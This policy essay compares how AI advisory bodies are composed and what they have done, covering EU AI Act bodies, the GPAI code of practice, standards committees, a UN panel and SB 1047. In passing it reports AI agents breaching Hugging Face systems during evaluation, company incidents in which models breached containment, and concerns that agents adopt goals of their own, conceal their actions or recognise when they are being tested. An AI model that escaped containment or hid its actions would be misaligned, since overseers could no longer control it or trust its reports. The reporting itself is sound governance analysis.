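The AI Act puts stakeholders and independent experts in separate bodies, much like the EU's system for workplace chemicals. But nothing requires the experts to publish a risk assessment before the stakeholders discuss what to do, so this is not two-stage advice.

The European Commission's *Article 67* page gives the membership rule for the Advisory Forum, the stakeholders' body. Members must be a balanced selection from industry, start-ups, small firms, civil society and academia. The rule also requires balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, and between small and larger firms, but sets no numbers. Five public and standards bodies, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, have permanent seats.

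The Commission chose 174 members from more than 700 applicants. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which has a member on the Forum, complained that only 36 of them, about a fifth, represent organisations registered as non-profits (ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026)). That count alone doesn't show a breach, because universities are also non-commercial, and the Forum would be evenly split between commercial and non-commercial members if another 51 came from universities or similar institutions. But the word "balanced" settles little without a number, because the Act lists civil society and academia separately without specifying how large either should be.

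The delay was a more serious problem. Applications closed in September 2025, but the Commission did not announce the members until June 2026. In April, a group of civil society organisations and researchers protested in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* (2026) that officials were discussing prohibitions and high-risk systems mainly among themselves, and that people without contacts in Brussels found it hard to contribute. During the same months, EU lawmakers were amending the Act.

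The Forum elected its co-chairs on 16 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, represents non-commercial views, and Catarina Santos Nunes, of the Portuguese analytics company Starkdata, represents commercial ones.

The Forum prepares opinions when the Commission or the AI Board, which represents national governments, requests them, so the officials it advises largely decide which subjects it covers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026), they must consult it on requests for new standards. This may turn out to be its most useful power.

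### The Scientific Panel

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for the Scientific Panel, which has 60 independent experts. Members may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publish their interests. The regulation provides for expertise across disciplines, including fundamental rights, and for gender balance where possible. It does not require a range of views on how dangerous AI is.

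Nationality is the most detailed criterion. Each EU country, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein should have between one and three members, and at least four fifths of the panel must come from these countries. The European Commission can depart from the rule if a country has no qualified applicant or if the panel would otherwise lack expertise it needs. The Commission lists 49 members from these countries, one more than the minimum. Every EU country has at least one member, but Liechtenstein has none.

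This rule takes up 29 seats before anyone can choose freely, and it is impossible to say whether stronger candidates lost out. But the roster doesn't appear to lack technical knowledge. It includes Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner; Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded the testing organisation Apollo Research; and Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who used to work at OpenAI. Former employees can bring inside knowledge without a current employer's interests, though their knowledge goes out of date.

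The panel can, without being asked, send the Commission's AI Office a formal alert about a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. An alert needs the support of a majority of all members, which is 31 votes on a full panel. The AI Office must then decide within two weeks whether to act.

Asking a company for information is easier because the member leading a task needs the support of only a third of the panel, or 20 members. A minority that suspects a problem can therefore look for evidence before it has to persuade the rest. The AI Office can still refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate, and only the few members working on the task may see the reply.

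The regulation does less to protect technical dissent. It requires the panel's opinions to be public, with exceptions for trade secrets and the EU's strategic interests, but it gives members no right to publish a minority opinion. The panel could add that right to its rules of procedure, but its secretariat, which the Commission provides, would have to agree.

On 9 October 2026 the AI Act scientific panel held a special meeting about incidents in which companies lost control of AI models. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to report every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the breach affected the EU, and what they had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

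The panel has therefore visibly influenced the regulator's questions, while the Forum is still settling its programme. This is only weak evidence that experts are more useful than stakeholders, because although the Commission announced both bodies on the same day, it gave them different powers, and the incidents fell within the panel's remit.

### One safety provision through four drafts

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind the leading chatbots, to assess and reduce systemic risks. A code of practice gives the details. A company can sign the code to help show that it complies, or show this in another way.

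Thirteen independent experts, who chaired and vice-chaired four working groups, drafted the code between November 2024 and July 2025. Companies, civil society groups, academics and others commented on each draft. The think tank interface said the most contentious measure was arguably compulsory outside assessment before a model's release, which it supported despite mounting opposition from industry. Outside assessors review the company's risk management and test whether they can make the model behave harmfully.

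| Version | Outside assessment before release |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Companies should ensure enough testing by independent experts, in general terms |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Required, but companies could exempt themselves more easily than under the third draft |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Required, unless a company could rely on its own expertise or on the assessment of a "similarly safe" model |
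| Final code, July 2025 | Required, unless the model is similarly safe or safer than an earlier one, or the company searched early and found no qualified assessor |

Observers judged the third draft differently. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, said that it weakened the requirements for third-party evaluation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, considered the code as a whole much weaker than the first draft, but welcomed that the third draft made outside assessment harder to avoid than the second had. Both views could be right, since the two organisations were comparing the third draft with different things.

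The final version no longer allowed a company to skip the assessment because it trusted its own staff. It was also more precise than the first draft, which left "enough" undefined. The remaining exemption for similarly safe models could still cover many releases by a company that improves its models in small steps. Consultation seems to have weakened this provision and then strengthened it.

It is harder to say why the drafts changed, because they do not record whose comments led to which change. The drafters also had little time for the second version. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs described it as a work in progress and attributed this to the short interval since the first round of feedback.

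Both sides also had some leverage. The law firm Slaughter and May noted that several large developers had said they would not sign the earlier version. But if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could impose common rules. A deadlock would therefore not have left developers free of obligations, as it did the companies in the American talks on facial recognition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

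Other parts of the code got weaker. Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the third draft dropped performance indicators included in the second. The third draft also moved privacy to a list of risks that companies could choose whether to assess, according to CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). After the final version appeared, a group of European Parliament members alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute removals of public transparency provisions and weaker provisions on assessing and reducing risk (IAPP). One of them, Brando Benifei, also said they had secured important provisions on fundamental rights.

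Industry had the opposite complaint. The Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code* warned that regulatory overreach would put signatories at a disadvantage. In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, Küsters thought the big American companies had influenced the same draft so much that it risked merely legitimising what they already did. Complaints from both directions may show only that each side hoped for more, not that the drafters found the right level.

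A stronger text does not guarantee safer models either. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter that says the most demanding obligations still rest on companies' own declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

### Who writes the standards

The AI Act also relies on technical standards for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A company that follows an approved standard can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC gave the work of writing these standards to a joint committee, JTC 21.

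National standards bodies send specialists to the committee. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. Several members worked for Microsoft, IBM, Amazon or Google.

The count is good evidence of unequal numbers but weaker evidence of control, because the members try to reach consensus and countries, not the specialists, cast the final vote. Company engineers also know which tests are feasible. European groups for consumers and workers can take part but cannot vote. Their difficulty is mostly time, because the work takes many long meetings and a large company can send someone to each.

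Nobody has compared the committee's drafts with standards written by independent experts for the same purpose, so the effect of companies' weight in the committee on the drafts' content is still a prediction. The delay is easier to observe, since the standards missed their original 2025 deadline. In October of that year, CEN and CENELEC decided to let a small drafting group finish the most delayed texts and to allow publication without a separate final vote if the earlier vote succeeded. This saves months but removes one opportunity for a country to object.

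### Forty experts from every region

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The UN received more than 2,600 applications. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the proposed members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

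Regional balance requires giving up less expertise when there are many applicants to choose from. The UN chose about one in 65 applicants, whereas the EU's Advisory Forum accepted about one in four. A rule that reserves a seat for a small country limits the choice more, because that country may have only a few specialists.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, on 21 September 2026. It concerned an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel identified three conditions that came together: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel's more serious concern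 was that present training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do.

The brief was hardly a lowest-common-denominator outcome. Its announcement warned that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is blunt language for a panel of 40 people from all regions. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat its uncertainty as reassuring either. However, its members are independent experts who do not speak for governments, so the brief can't show what a panel of national representatives would have written. A concrete incident is also easier to agree on than a forecast.

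Metzinger's last red line was about the same danger. The incident strengthens the case that the 2018 group should have taken it more seriously, but it does not show that a ban would have been workable.

### Describing disagreement instead of settling it

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio, grew out of the summit that the UK held at Bletchley Park in 2023. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the independent writers have full discretion over the content, so governments cannot veto it. The second full report came out in February 2026 even though the United States withheld its support.

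When experts disagree, the writers describe the disagreement. The first full report, from January 2025, said that some experts considered loss of control implausible, others considered it likely, and a third group thought it unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. An interim version in 2024 also recorded a dissent by the Irish adviser, who feared that its language would give readers too bleak an impression.

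Listing the experts' views avoids the mistake of the solvent committee that settled on 20 ppm, since nobody has to sign a figure they don't believe. However, an official still has to decide which experts to trust. The official also learns little from the list about how many people hold each view or how good their reasons are.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) began as a draft by eight experts, including Bengio. They sent it for comment to more than 100 participants from 11 countries at a conference in Singapore, including people from AI companies, governments and civil society. Agreement was probably easier because they were only choosing research topics, and nobody had to accept limits on their own products.

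Several of these bodies share members. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the EU's Scientific Panel and chaired one of the working groups that drafted the code of practice. Three other drafters of the code, Matthias Samwald, Markus Anderljung and Céline Castets-Renard, are also on the Scientific Panel. These members know the subject well, but agreement between the bodies is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the same people may bring the same mistakes to each one.

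### An American board that never met

California's bill SB 1047 would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models and reserved five of its seats. One member each would have come from the open-source community and the AI industry, and three would have been experts, one each in AI safety, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four members. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

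The list mixed balance by interest with balance by discipline. It reserved one seat for industry and none for consumers or workers, but the four open seats could have shifted the board's balance in any direction.

### Does AI need more balance than older fields?

The observed effects of membership on AI advice are mostly changes in wording, such as the removal of "red lines". The general arguments about how much balance AI advisory bodies need are predictions.

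Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, argue for broader representation. They list seven kinds of expertise, from technical practitioners to affected communities, and say that none can replace another. They would give stakeholder groups a veto over high-risk uses. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to identify a community's legitimate representatives and that people may behave strategically.

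As with limits on chemicals, giving each group a veto protects the public only if a model stays unreleased until the groups agree. If the model is already on sale, the company can use its veto to keep it on sale.

A more specific argument for including company staff is that they have information outsiders lack. The leading AI companies use their models before the public does, and they hold the records of what went wrong in training and testing. Outsiders struggled to judge workplace chemicals from unpublished company studies, and AI should be harder to judge because it changes from year to year. On this view, a panel without company staff will always be working from old information.

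A seat on an advisory body does not oblige its holder to disclose anything. *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025) describes the Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded in 2016 and which now has more than 120 partner organisations. Most are civil society groups, but companies supply part of its budget. Access Now, a digital rights group, left in 2020 because it saw no evidence that the partnership had changed how its corporate members behaved. Leibowicz, who worked on the projects the study covers, sees the tension over industry's role as typical of such bodies. The study's interviews covered participants' views of the process and did not test whether it changed the companies' products.

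The other argument for balance is that experts disagree far more about AI than about benzene. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad. The median answer was 5% for two wordings of the question and 10% for a third. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

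When opinions are this far apart, the choice of members can determine the answer. Suppose five members of a nine-person panel put some risk at 1% and four put it at 20%. If the ministry replaces one of the five with someone who puts it at 20%, the median rises from 1% to 20%, although nobody has learned anything new about the risk. The mean rises only from 9.4% to 11.6%, but no member of either panel believes the risk is near 10%.

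This is a good reason to balance a panel by viewpoint and publish the spread of opinion, but not to give seats to stakeholders, because the disagreement is among specialists. A rule on viewpoints would also have to define which views qualify, the difficulty Judge Silberman raised about food safety.

One argument for less balance is that a few AI companies have a great deal of money at stake and can afford to send people to every meeting, which makes advisory bodies easier to capture than in most fields. An open invitation to stakeholders is likely to bring in more of these companies' staff, consultants and customers than anyone else.

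Some factual questions about AI are also easier to test than the effects of a chemical. Assessors can measure within weeks whether a model helps a novice plan a cyberattack, while studying whether a chemical causes leukaemia takes decades. People with the necessary skills and access can run the AI test without a trade association's involvement. The result may not carry over to real use, especially if the model recognises that it is being tested. Stakeholders still have a claim to be heard on how much risk to accept.

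Much therefore depends on whether independent experts can get information from AI companies without those companies having seats on the advisory bodies. The EU has begun to try this. The AI Act lets the Commission fine companies that withhold information or give misleading answers, and the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic will be an early sign of whether this power is enough.
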